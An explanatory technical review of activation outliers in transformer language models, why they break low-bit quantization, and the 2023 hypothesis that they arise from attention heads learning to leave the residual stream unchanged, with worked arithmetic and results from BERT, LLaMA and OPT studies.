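# Activation outliers, quantization and attention heads that learn not to update

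## Background: attention, normalization and low-precision arithmetic

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, while the numbers learned in training are called weights. In most trained transformers, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers cause little trouble in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, but they interfere with quantization, which converts a model to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers so that it needs less memory and energy.

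*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023), a paper from Qualcomm's research arm, attributes activation outliers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A head often has nothing to add, and the paper argues that because of softmax, the function that computes attention weights, the easiest way to add nothing is to produce extreme values. If this is right, a transformer whose heads can switch off directly should develop no large outliers and should lose little accuracy when its activations are quantized to 8 or 4 bits.

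### The residual stream and attention heads

Every token in a transformer has a running vector, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream: the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. One coordinate of the stream is a channel. Two kinds of block take turns along the way. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. Since a block can only add, whatever it puts into a channel stays there until another block adds the negative. A large value from an early layer can therefore last through most of the network. (Models with "post-norm", explained below, are a partial exception.)

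An attention block contains several parallel heads. BERT-base, a Google text encoder and the source of much of the early evidence on outliers, has 12 per layer. Attention is usually described as joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the results. We can therefore ask how much a single head adds to the stream for a single token, and whether that amount is close to zero.

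Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out the computation inside a head. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$, which yields the attention scores:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in BERT-base. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head sums the values with those weights:

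$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A final matrix maps $c_i$ back to the width of the residual stream. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

Softmax gives every visible token some weight, because exponentials are always positive, and its division step makes the weights sum to one. A head must therefore distribute all of its attention among the visible tokens, even when none of them contains useful information.

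Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The ratio of two weights is $e$ raised to the difference of their scores. A logit is a score before softmax, and the logit gap is the difference between the score of one favoured token and the scores of the others. A gap of 2.3 gives the favoured token about ten times the weight of another token, and a gap of 9.2 gives it about ten thousand times the weight, but no finite gap reduces the other token's weight to exactly zero.

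The head's output is thus a weighted average of value vectors, so low scores for every token do not by themselves make it small. If all the values were the same vector, the output would be that vector whatever the scores. Unless values happen to cancel one another, the output can be near zero in two ways. First, the head can put nearly all of its weight on tokens whose values are tiny. Suppose that a comma has a value of length 0.01 and that every other token has one of length 1. With 98 percent of the weight on the comma, the output has a length of at most 0.03; with equal weights over fifty tokens, including the comma, it can reach 0.98. Second, a factor outside the softmax, such as a learned number between 0 and 1, can multiply the whole output. This is called gated attention.

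A head abstains, or performs a no-op (also called a no-update), when it adds almost nothing to the residual stream for a given token. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one or a delimiter such as a comma, that receives most of a head's attention regardless of the text's content.

### Normalization

Blocks do not work on vectors of arbitrary size. A normalization step rescales them, and in older models this step is LayerNorm, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write as

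$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own channels, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, one pair per channel. Many newer models, among them Meta's Llama family, use the simpler RMSNorm. It skips the mean and divides by the length of the vector:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\sqrt{d}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

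with $d$ the number of channels.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both shrink the other channels when one channel is very large. A vector of 768 channels, the width of BERT-base, with 767 channels at 1 and one at 100 has a length of about 104. RMSNorm (with $\gamma$ at 1) multiplies it by 0.27, which reduces the ordinary channels to 0.27 and the outlier to 27. If the outlier is 10,000 instead, it still comes out below 28, because no channel can exceed $\sqrt{768}$, while the ordinary channels drop to 0.003. Normalization therefore caps what an outlier can contribute to the next block, and a model needs a far larger value before normalization to get a dominant one after it.

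Where the step sits makes a difference too. With $F$ for an attention or feed-forward block, the two common arrangements are

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$$

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm. Xiong and colleagues proved that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which make training unstable at a high learning rate. Engineers therefore have to start with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly, which is called warm-up. In one German–English translation experiment, a post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up.

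Pre-norm has since become the usual choice. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes it as prevalent but notes that the stream can grow exponentially from layer to layer, and that some recent models instead normalize both the input and the output of each block. The stream can grow because a pre-norm model normalizes only the copy that each block receives, whereas a post-norm model normalizes the stream itself after every block. The pre-norm stream is normalized only once, just before the prediction. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) observed this growth in Llama and Qwen models, where one or two early blocks add extreme values that persist through the middle of the network until late blocks remove them by adding values of the opposite sign. Because BERT is post-norm, findings from it may not carry over unchanged to such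 models.

### Quantization

Low-precision arithmetic replaces each real number by one of a small set of evenly spaced levels. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard form, uniform quantization, as

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{x}{s} \right\rceil + z;\; 0,\; 2^b-1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

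The scale $s$ is the distance between two neighbouring levels, the zero point $z$ is the integer that represents real zero, and $b$ is the bit width. The half-brackets mean rounding to the nearest integer. The clamp replaces any value outside the available range with the nearest endpoint. The hardware stores and multiplies $x_{\text{int}}$, which effectively means computing with $\hat{x}$.

Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to Nagel and colleagues. Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OneComp* that a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Quantizing only the weights saves that memory, but fast integer multiplication requires the activations to be integers too, and the outliers are in the activations. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit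 activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. Post-training quantization converts a finished model without retraining it, using at most a small sample of data to choose the scales. Quantization-aware training simulates the low precision while the model learns.

Quantization introduces rounding error and clipping error. Rounding moves a value inside the range by at most half a step, $s/2$. Clipping moves a value outside the range to the nearest end, and this error has no upper limit. A larger scale $s$ widens the range, which reduces clipping error but makes rounding coarser.

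An example shows how badly this can go. In the symmetric version of the scheme the zero point is 0 and the scale is the largest absolute value divided by $2^{b-1}-1$, which is 127 for 8-bit integers (INT8). Suppose that the activations in a tensor, the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next, all lie between −3 and 3. The step is then 3/127, about 0.024, which is fine enough for most purposes. Now add one activation of 735. That figure is realistic: Bondarenko and colleagues measured it as the average maximum at the attention-layer outputs of a BERT-base model. The step becomes 735/127, or 5.79. Every value smaller than 2.89 in size rounds to zero, and the few between 2.89 and 3 come back as 5.79. A narrower range rescues the ordinary values and sacrifices the outlier:

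| Range of the quantizer | Step | Levels left for values within ±3 | Error on the value 735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.024 | 255 | 732 |
| ±30 | 0.24 | 27 | 705 |
| ±735 | 5.79 | 3 | 0 |

If the outlier matters to the model's output, no row of this table is acceptable. With 4 bits the divisor is 7 instead of 127, so much smaller outliers do the same damage. An outlier must exceed 762 to round every value within ±3 to zero in 8 bits, but it only has to exceed 42 in 4 bits.

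Activations can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per channel. A per-tensor quantizer, the kind described so far, uses one scale for the whole table, a per-token quantizer uses one for each row, and a per-channel quantizer uses one for each column. Per-channel scales seem the natural choice when a few columns hold all the large values. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the three on OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. The 66-billion-parameter version averaged 69.5 percent over four benchmarks at 16 bits. With INT8 activations, it averaged 33.1 percent with a per-tensor scale, 32.9 percent with per-token scales and 69.4 percent with per-channel scales.

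They could only simulate that last result. A matrix multiplication computes each output as a sum over channels,

$$y_{ik} = \sum_j x_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

and a scale that belongs to the token $i$ or to the output $k$ can wait outside the sum until the integer arithmetic is over. A scale that belongs to the input channel $j$ sits inside the sum and differs from term to term, so the hardware would have to interrupt its fast integer routine to apply it. The obstacle has not gone away: *MUXQ* (2026) still rejects per-channel activation scales as hard to support efficiently on accelerators, and settles for per-token and per-tensor ones.

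### Measuring outliers and telling them apart

An outlier, in the broad sense, is an activation far larger than the others in its tensor. Bondarenko and colleagues use a cut-off of six standard deviations from the mean. To compare whole models they also report the largest absolute value and the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a set of activations $x$ with mean $\mu$,

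$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis over the channels of one token at one layer. A normal distribution gives about 3, and higher values mean heavier tails. Kurtosis does not depend on units, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged.

Kurtosis can distinguish a general growth in activations from growth in only a few of them. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) tracked variance and kurtosis through a fine-tuned 12-layer transformer on 64 validation samples. The average variance roughly doubled, from 0.25 at the embeddings to 0.58 at layer 11, while kurtosis rose from 9 to 271, so most of the change was in the tail of the distribution.

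However, kurtosis figures from different papers are often not comparable. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) takes the root-mean-square size of each channel across inputs, then computes a ratio of moments from those sizes. This ratio equals 1 when all channels are equally large and can rise to the number of channels when one dominates, so a value of 3 does not indicate a normal distribution.

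A high kurtosis also doesn't show where the large values are, and two patterns need separate names. The first, massive activations, occurs in a few channels of a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to an activation whose size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median around it. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in the stream of a short sentence meet this definition. The largest measured 2,622, against a median of 0.2. All of them are in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later found across several models that the affected channels spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

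A residual sink, by contrast, is a channel that is unusually large for nearly all tokens. The name comes from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and can be confusing because an attention sink is a token, not a channel. Earlier papers use the terms "outlier features" or "outlier dimensions", sometimes for either pattern.

A massive activation can occur in a channel that also has large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no such overlap in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, where they counted 10 and 25 channels, respectively, with large values at many tokens. But in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found that channel 1423 was above 1,000 on the first token and also persistently large on most other tokens. The number of tokens involved is therefore a safer way to distinguish the two kinds of outlier than the channel.

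Which quantizer helps depends on where the outliers occur. If a massive activation occurs at a single token, per-token scales limit the loss of precision to that token's row. A residual sink puts a large value in every row, so per-token scales give almost no benefit. Xiao and colleagues found this second pattern in the OPT models, where a channel with an outlier had it at all tokens, so per-token scales did no better than a single scale for the whole tensor.

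## 2019 to 2022: idle heads and outliers are found separately

In 2019, researchers examining what BERT had learned about grammar noticed attention heads that seem to do nothing. In 2021, engineers trying to run BERT in 8-bit arithmetic came across activation outliers. The early work did not connect the two, apart from one appendix and one set of attention maps, both described below.

### Heads that attend to separators

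BERT's input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each made of two paragraphs and up to 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separators. Each segment has only two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64. Heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, and heads in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas.

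Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is "a sort of no-op" for cases where a head's function does not apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8 percent of the time. Words that are not nouns, to which this function does not apply, mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator instead gathers a summary of its passage for other heads to read. A head building such a summary should attend broadly when it updates the separator, but more than 90 percent of the attention from separators went to separators.

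They tested the idea by computing how strongly BERT's training loss $L$ responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for the separator's weights are very small. With $c_i$ for the head's output, as before, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight on the separator is small if the separator's value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Both would fit a no-op. But the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed, which softmax does not permit, because attention withdrawn from the separator has to go to other tokens, whose values may matter a good deal. The test is therefore good evidence that the separator contributes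 little, but it is not evidence that the head could just as well attend elsewhere.

A measurement summarised in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to reduces the special tokens' share of the attention. Their vectors are therefore comparatively short, as a no-op requires.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) saw the same pattern in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. One frequent type was the vertical stripe, in which nearly every token attends to the same one or two tokens. These were almost always the classification token and the separators. They then disabled heads one at a time by giving every token the same weight, $1/L$ for a text of $L$ tokens. On every task, disabling some of the heads improved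 the score, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on one task. They took this as a sign that BERT has more heads than it needs, and did not propose that heads attend to these tokens as a no-op.

However, their intervention does not silence a head, because a head with uniform weights writes the average of all value vectors into the residual stream. An idle head would therefore start writing. This often did no harm, which suggests that BERT can tolerate some noise from a single head, at least after fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to one task).

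### Why 8-bit BERT fails

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests, and then quantized its weights and activations to 8 bits. The average score fell from 83.06 to 71.03. Quantizing only the weights gave 83.23 and quantizing only the activations gave 70.25, so the drop came from quantizing the activations.

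To find out which activations hurt performance when quantized, they left one kind at a time unquantized, quantized the rest, and kept the weights at full precision. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the score was 84.91 without quantization and 42.67 with every activation quantized. Leaving the softmax output unquantized raised the score only to 50.35. Leaving the residual sum after the feed-forward block unquantized raised it to 82.56, and doing so only in layers 10 and 11 raised it to 81.24.

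This sum is the $x + F(x)$ of the post-norm formula. In layer 11, the feed-forward output $F(x)$ contained strong outliers and its input $x$ had a far smaller range, but their sum had to be quantized with a single scale. The outliers occurred in the same few channels across texts and tended to occur at separator tokens.

Bondarenko and colleagues could restore most of the accuracy by keeping the worst tensors in 16 bits. Their alternative was to sort the 768 channels by range and split them into a few equal groups, each with its own scale. Sorting puts all the outliers in one group, so they reduce precision only in that group.

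In March 2026, Kaliaperumal repeated these experiments in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, using one random seed and one task, QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table compares the QNLI accuracies, in percent, with those from 2021.

| Activations of BERT-base | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 91.58 | 89.66 |
| 8 bits, one scale per tensor | 52.32 | 54.33 |
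| Worst tensors in 16 bits, rest in 8 | 90.41 | 89.42 |
| 8 bits, three groups of reordered channels | 91.07 | 66.12 |
| 8 bits, largest 0.1 percent of values clipped | – | 50.54 |

The collapse and the 16-bit remedy replicate well, but the grouping does not, probably because the methods differ. Kaliaperumal describes the reordering as spreading the largest channels across the groups, whereas the 2021 procedure collected them in one. BERT-base has two dominant channels, so spreading them out would degrade two groups. That would leave no group intact when there are two, one when there are three, and two when there are four. Consistent with this, accuracy was 49.46 percent with two groups, 66.12 percent with three and 86.18 percent with four.

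Clipping gave about 50.54 percent accuracy at every threshold from 99 to 99.99 percent. Kaliaperumal infers that the outliers carry information the model needs. But the model may have been giving the same answer to every question. The 50.54 percent and the 49.46 percent for two groups add up to exactly 100, as they would if the model always answered "yes" in one case and always "no" in the other. If so, we can learn little from this result about what the clipped values were for.

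### Two channels out of 768

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found more direct evidence that BERT depends on its outliers. They searched for channels where both learned LayerNorm parameters, the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, lie at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, channels 308 and 381 qualified. Setting these two channels' LayerNorm parameters to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

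This raised BERT's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random channels raised it to 2.31 on average. In the fine-tuned models, scores fell by 27.9 points on MNLI and by 44.1 on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity. Disabling random pairs of channels lowered scores by about one point at most. Several other models had similar channels, including GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, although disabling one channel in GPT-2 raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2.

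BERT lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task, when channels 308 and 381 were disabled before fine-tuning instead of after it. So the finished model relies on these channels, but further training can largely replace whatever they do, which matters for any attempt to build a transformer without outliers.

Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT from scratch to see when the outliers appear. The LayerNorm parameters began to drift apart after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. The researchers left open whether one change caused the other.

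### Outliers in larger models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, extended the study of outliers from BERT to text generators with billions of weights. They examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. An extreme value on the first token alone does not meet this definition, so these outlier features are closer to residual sinks than to massive activations.

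In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier channels to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000 percent. Zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1 percent. Zeroing the outlier channels also reduced the largest attention weight from about 40 percent to about 20 percent on average. The outliers evidently help heads concentrate their attention, though the experiment does not show on which tokens.

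The best-known result of the paper is a jump at about 6.7 billion weights:

| Model | Weights | Perplexity | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairseq (Meta) | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq (Meta) | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq (Meta) | 13 billion | 12.5 | 100% | 73% |

The apparently abrupt jump between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters comes from comparing models from two developers. Within the Fairseq series, the change happens between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity, they found that it was gradual, and concluded that size is only one of the factors.

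The damage from quantization grows with the outliers. With one 8-bit scale per tensor, the perplexity of the 13-billion-weight model rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 2.7-billion-weight model's 15.11 at the same precision. Dettmers and colleagues also quantized OPT models of up to 175 billion weights, where ordinary 8-bit methods reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. They did not count outliers in models with more than 13 billion weights, so the evidence for the largest models was still indirect.

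### Three remedies from 2022

Dettmers and colleagues kept the outliers in 16 bits. Their method, also called LLM.int8(), splits every matrix multiplication in two. Channels that contain a value of 6 or more go through a 16-bit multiplication, and the remaining 99.9 percent of values go through an 8-bit one:

$$y_{ik} \approx \sum_{j \in O} x_{ij}\, w_{jk} \;+\; s_i\, t_k \sum_{j \notin O} x^{\text{int}}_{ij}\, w^{\text{int}}_{jk}$$

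where $O$ is the set of outlier channels, $s_i$ the scale of token $i$ and $t_k$ the scale of output $k$. This brought the 13-billion model back to 12.45 and preserved the accuracy of the 175-billion model. It halves the memory, but the splitting takes time. In a feed-forward layer of the size used at 6.7 billion weights, it ran at 0.86 times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and only at the largest sizes was it faster, reaching 1.81 times at 175 billion.

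SmoothQuant, the method of Xiao and colleagues, moves part of the outlier into the weights. It divides each activation channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$x_{ij}\, w_{jk} = \frac{x_{ij}}{s_j}\cdot s_j w_{jk}, \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|x_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|w_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose the activations in an outlier channel reach 60 and those in an ordinary channel reach 1.5, while the weights of both reach 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the factors are 10 and 1.58, so the activations fall to 6 and 0.95. The ratio between them falls from 40 to about 6, but the weights of the outlier channel grow from 0.6 to 6. A per-channel scale would normally sit inside the sum and slow the hardware down, but here it becomes part of the stored weights. Xiao and colleagues found that 0.5 suits most models, but that GLM-130B, in which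 about 30 percent of activations are outliers, needed a higher value such as 0.75. If $\alpha$ is too high, the weights become as hard to quantize as the activations were.

In BERT, much of the outliers' size comes from LayerNorm. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, found that the learned scale $\gamma$ is unusually large in the same channels where the output has outliers, including channel 308. They removed $\gamma$ from LayerNorm, quantized the milder output, and then multiplied $\gamma$ back in, both in the next block's weights and on the residual path. This raised the cosine similarity between the 6-bit and original activations after the attention blocks from 93.3–98.6 percent, depending on the layer, to 98.7–99.4 percent, while the weights lost almost no precision.

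Wei and colleagues also found that some outliers can be clipped without reducing accuracy. When they lowered all values between 10 and 100 to 10 inside the feed-forward blocks of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, accuracy on QNLI stayed at 91.02 percent. This affected only about 3 percent of tokens. Clipping to a lower limit reduced accuracy to 85.93 percent. These results are compatible with *BERT Busters*, because a value clipped to 10 is still large, whereas zeroing a channel removes it. They also found that the sharpest outliers belong to tokens such as the separator and the comma, the same kinds of token that idle heads were found to attend to in 2019.

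All three remedies start from a finished model and accept that it has outliers.

### Token frequency as a cause

Separators and commas are also among the most frequent tokens in the training data. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) measured the correlation between the values in channels 308 and 381 and the token's frequency in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random channels, and leaving out the special tokens did not change the overall trend. With both channels disabled, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom when filling in masked words.

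Channel 381's correlation with frequency peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also does the most damage. Channel 308 correlates strongly with frequency in the early layers, but disabling it damages word prediction most in the late layers, so frequency is a poor guide to its function.

Results on other kinds of data were also mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and a speech model, and suggested that their small vocabularies, of 30 to 40 tokens, might be the reason. They found outliers in a vision transformer, where disabling two channels cut accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. Image patches have no word frequencies, so word frequency cannot be the whole cause.

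Their attention maps suggest another possibility. They compared the heads of layer 10 on an example sentence pair with and without the two channels, and the vertical stripes disappeared when the channels were removed. Frequency, outlier size and attention received tend to be high for the same tokens, and correlations alone cannot establish which of them drives the others.

### What remained unexplained

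Bondarenko and colleagues had already connected outliers to idle heads in an appendix to their 2021 paper. They saw that, on one input, a few query and key channels in one head of layer 11 made most tokens attend to the separator. Citing Clark and colleagues, they supposed that this attention pattern was useful and that the outliers "merely help to facilitate this behavior". They suggested that the outliers probably came from the large feed-forward layers and from long training without any penalty on large activations. They did not test either idea, and they did not argue until 2023 that outliers arise because heads learn not to update the residual stream.

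Kovaleva and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear why the outliers emerge. Wei and colleagues pointed to $\gamma$, but training also sets $\gamma$, which left open why it grows so large in a few channels. A preference for separators does not obviously require extreme values either. In a text of 128 tokens, a token whose logit is 7 above all the others already gets about 90 percent of the attention. By the end of 2022, nobody had explained why training widens the gap far beyond that point, or why it produces outliers at all.

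## 2023: the argument that outliers let heads do nothing

In June 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the outliers that had degraded their 8-bit BERT two years earlier came from attention heads learning not to update the representation. They based this four-step hypothesis on observations of two trained models.

### Where the outliers occur

They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, ran the validation texts through it, and recorded every outlier at the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11. More than 97 percent of these outliers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. All of them were in seven of the 768 channels: 123, 180, 225, 308, 381, 526 and 720. *BERT Busters* had picked out channels 308 and 381 from the LayerNorm parameters, but most of the outliers were in 180 and 720.

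Bondarenko and colleagues then examined attention head 3, which they matched to channel 180 by dividing the 768 channels of the residual stream into 12 consecutive blocks of 64, one per head. Channel 180 falls in the third block and channel 720 in the twelfth. This matching has little basis, because each head's query, key and value matrices read all 768 channels and the final matrix spreads the head's output over all 768 again. However, the attention patterns they found do not depend on the matching, and they saw similar ones in several other heads.

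In some texts, head 3 put almost all of its attention on separators, full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small, so the head added little more than noise to the residual stream. In other texts, much of the attention still went to these tokens but some went to ordinary words, which Bondarenko and colleagues call a selective update. Attention to these tokens can therefore weaken an update as well as prevent it. If a token puts 90 percent of its attention on a comma with a tiny value, the other tokens contribute at a tenth of full strength.

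An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. In 100 texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 95 percent of the tokens with extreme activations also received extreme amounts of attention, and their value vectors were comparatively small. The attention on them varied between 20 and 95 percent across heads and tokens, which fits a mechanism that scales a head's update by degrees better than one that only turns it on or off.

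The second model in the 2023 paper was a vision transformer (ViT) with 22 million weights, which cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and treats each patch as a token. More than 99 percent of its outliers were in ten channels. They mostly occurred at uninformative patches, such as background, and across the whole validation set they clustered along the edges of the images. A head in the following layer put most of its attention on the same patches. The value vectors of these patches were clearly shorter than the others, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggested that the model was too small, or its training too short, for a cleaner result. The paper's explanation therefore also covers outliers in vision models, which the frequency explanation of 2022 could not.

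This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the outliers influence the attention patterns or merely occur alongside them. In an earlier experiment, Puccetti and colleagues disabled channels 308 and 381 in BERT, and the vertical stripes disappeared from its attention maps, which favours the view that the outliers influence attention.

### The four steps

The hypothesis explains how a head that does nothing could give rise to huge activations in the layer before it:

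1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts most of its attention on a fixed set of tokens with little information, such as separators or background patches. Training can make the value vectors of these tokens small.
2. Keeping attention off all the other tokens requires a wide range of scores. A weight of exactly zero would require an infinite range.
3. LayerNorm stands between the residual stream and the scores, and it shrinks large values. The feed-forward block of the previous layer must therefore produce a very large value if enough of it is to survive normalization.
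4. Because softmax never reaches exactly zero, some gradient always remains that favours larger outliers. They tend to grow for as long as training continues.

Bondarenko and colleagues noted that step three also applies to pre-norm models. They tested the hypothesis by retraining models with modified attention, but simple arithmetic already provides a partial check of steps two to four.

### How wide the logit gap has to be

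Suppose that a head gives the sink token a score $g$ above that of $n$ other tokens, which all have the same score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the leak, meaning the total attention that still goes to those other tokens. From the softmax formula,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{n}{e^{g}+n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln\frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the logit gap $g$ for a text of 128 tokens, the length in the BERT experiments, and for one of 4,096 tokens.

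| Leak | Gap with 127 other tokens | Gap with 4,095 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 11.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.01% | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Each tenfold reduction of the leak adds only 2.3 to the gap, and making the text 32 times as long adds 3.5. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) measures the sink's lead over all the other tokens together as $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the sink's attention weight. This measure separates the two effects. At a leak of 1 percent, the lead is 4.6 whatever the length of the text, and the gap to any single token is larger by $\ln n$.

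An and colleagues use essentially the same formula to explain outliers in large language models. They let the gap go to infinity and conclude that a head needs extreme scores to do nothing. The limit is correct, but the weight on the sink passes 99 percent long before the scores become extreme.

A gap of this size doesn't require large queries or keys either. In BERT-base, where a key has 64 coordinates, the head divides the dot product of query and key by 8, so a gap of 9.4 means a difference of about 75 before the division. If the query points in the same direction as the difference between the sink's key and the other keys, a typical size of 1.1 per coordinate in both vectors is enough. If the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, they need about 1.5. The gap of 15.2 for the long text needs about 1.4 per coordinate when they are aligned. Real scores vary, and a head needs a wider gap if another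 token has an unusually high score, but that doesn't change the order of magnitude.

Pushing the leak towards zero also gains little, because the sink's own value vector is not exactly zero. If the sink's value vector has length 0.01 and those of the other tokens have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.020 at a leak of 1 percent, 0.011 at 0.1 percent, and 0.010 with no leak. Step two is true of exact zeros, but a head can come close to doing nothing with ordinary scores, so softmax alone does not explain activations in the hundreds.

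### What normalization adds

Step three has to supply the missing factor, but it supplies only part of it. With 768 channels and $\gamma$ at 1, normalization caps an outlier at just under 28. If the other channels have a typical size of 1, an outlier of 58 becomes 25 after normalization, and one of 735, as in BERT-base, becomes 27.7. Making the outlier almost thirteen times larger therefore increases the value the next block receives by only about a tenth.

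The smaller value would already do. Suppose that the key matrix passes the outlier channel on to each of the 64 key coordinates with a weight of 0.05. A normalized value of 25 then puts 1.25 into each coordinate, and a query with 1 in each coordinate produces a score of

$$\frac{64 \times 1.25}{8} = 10$$

With a weight of 0.125 instead of 0.05, a normalized value of 10 gives the same score, and an outlier of only 10.7 before normalization is enough to produce that value. Larger weights or a larger $\gamma$ can therefore replace a larger outlier. Increasing the outlier from 58 to 735 mainly shrinks the token's other channels, from 0.43 to 0.04 after normalization, so that its key hardly depends on which token it is.

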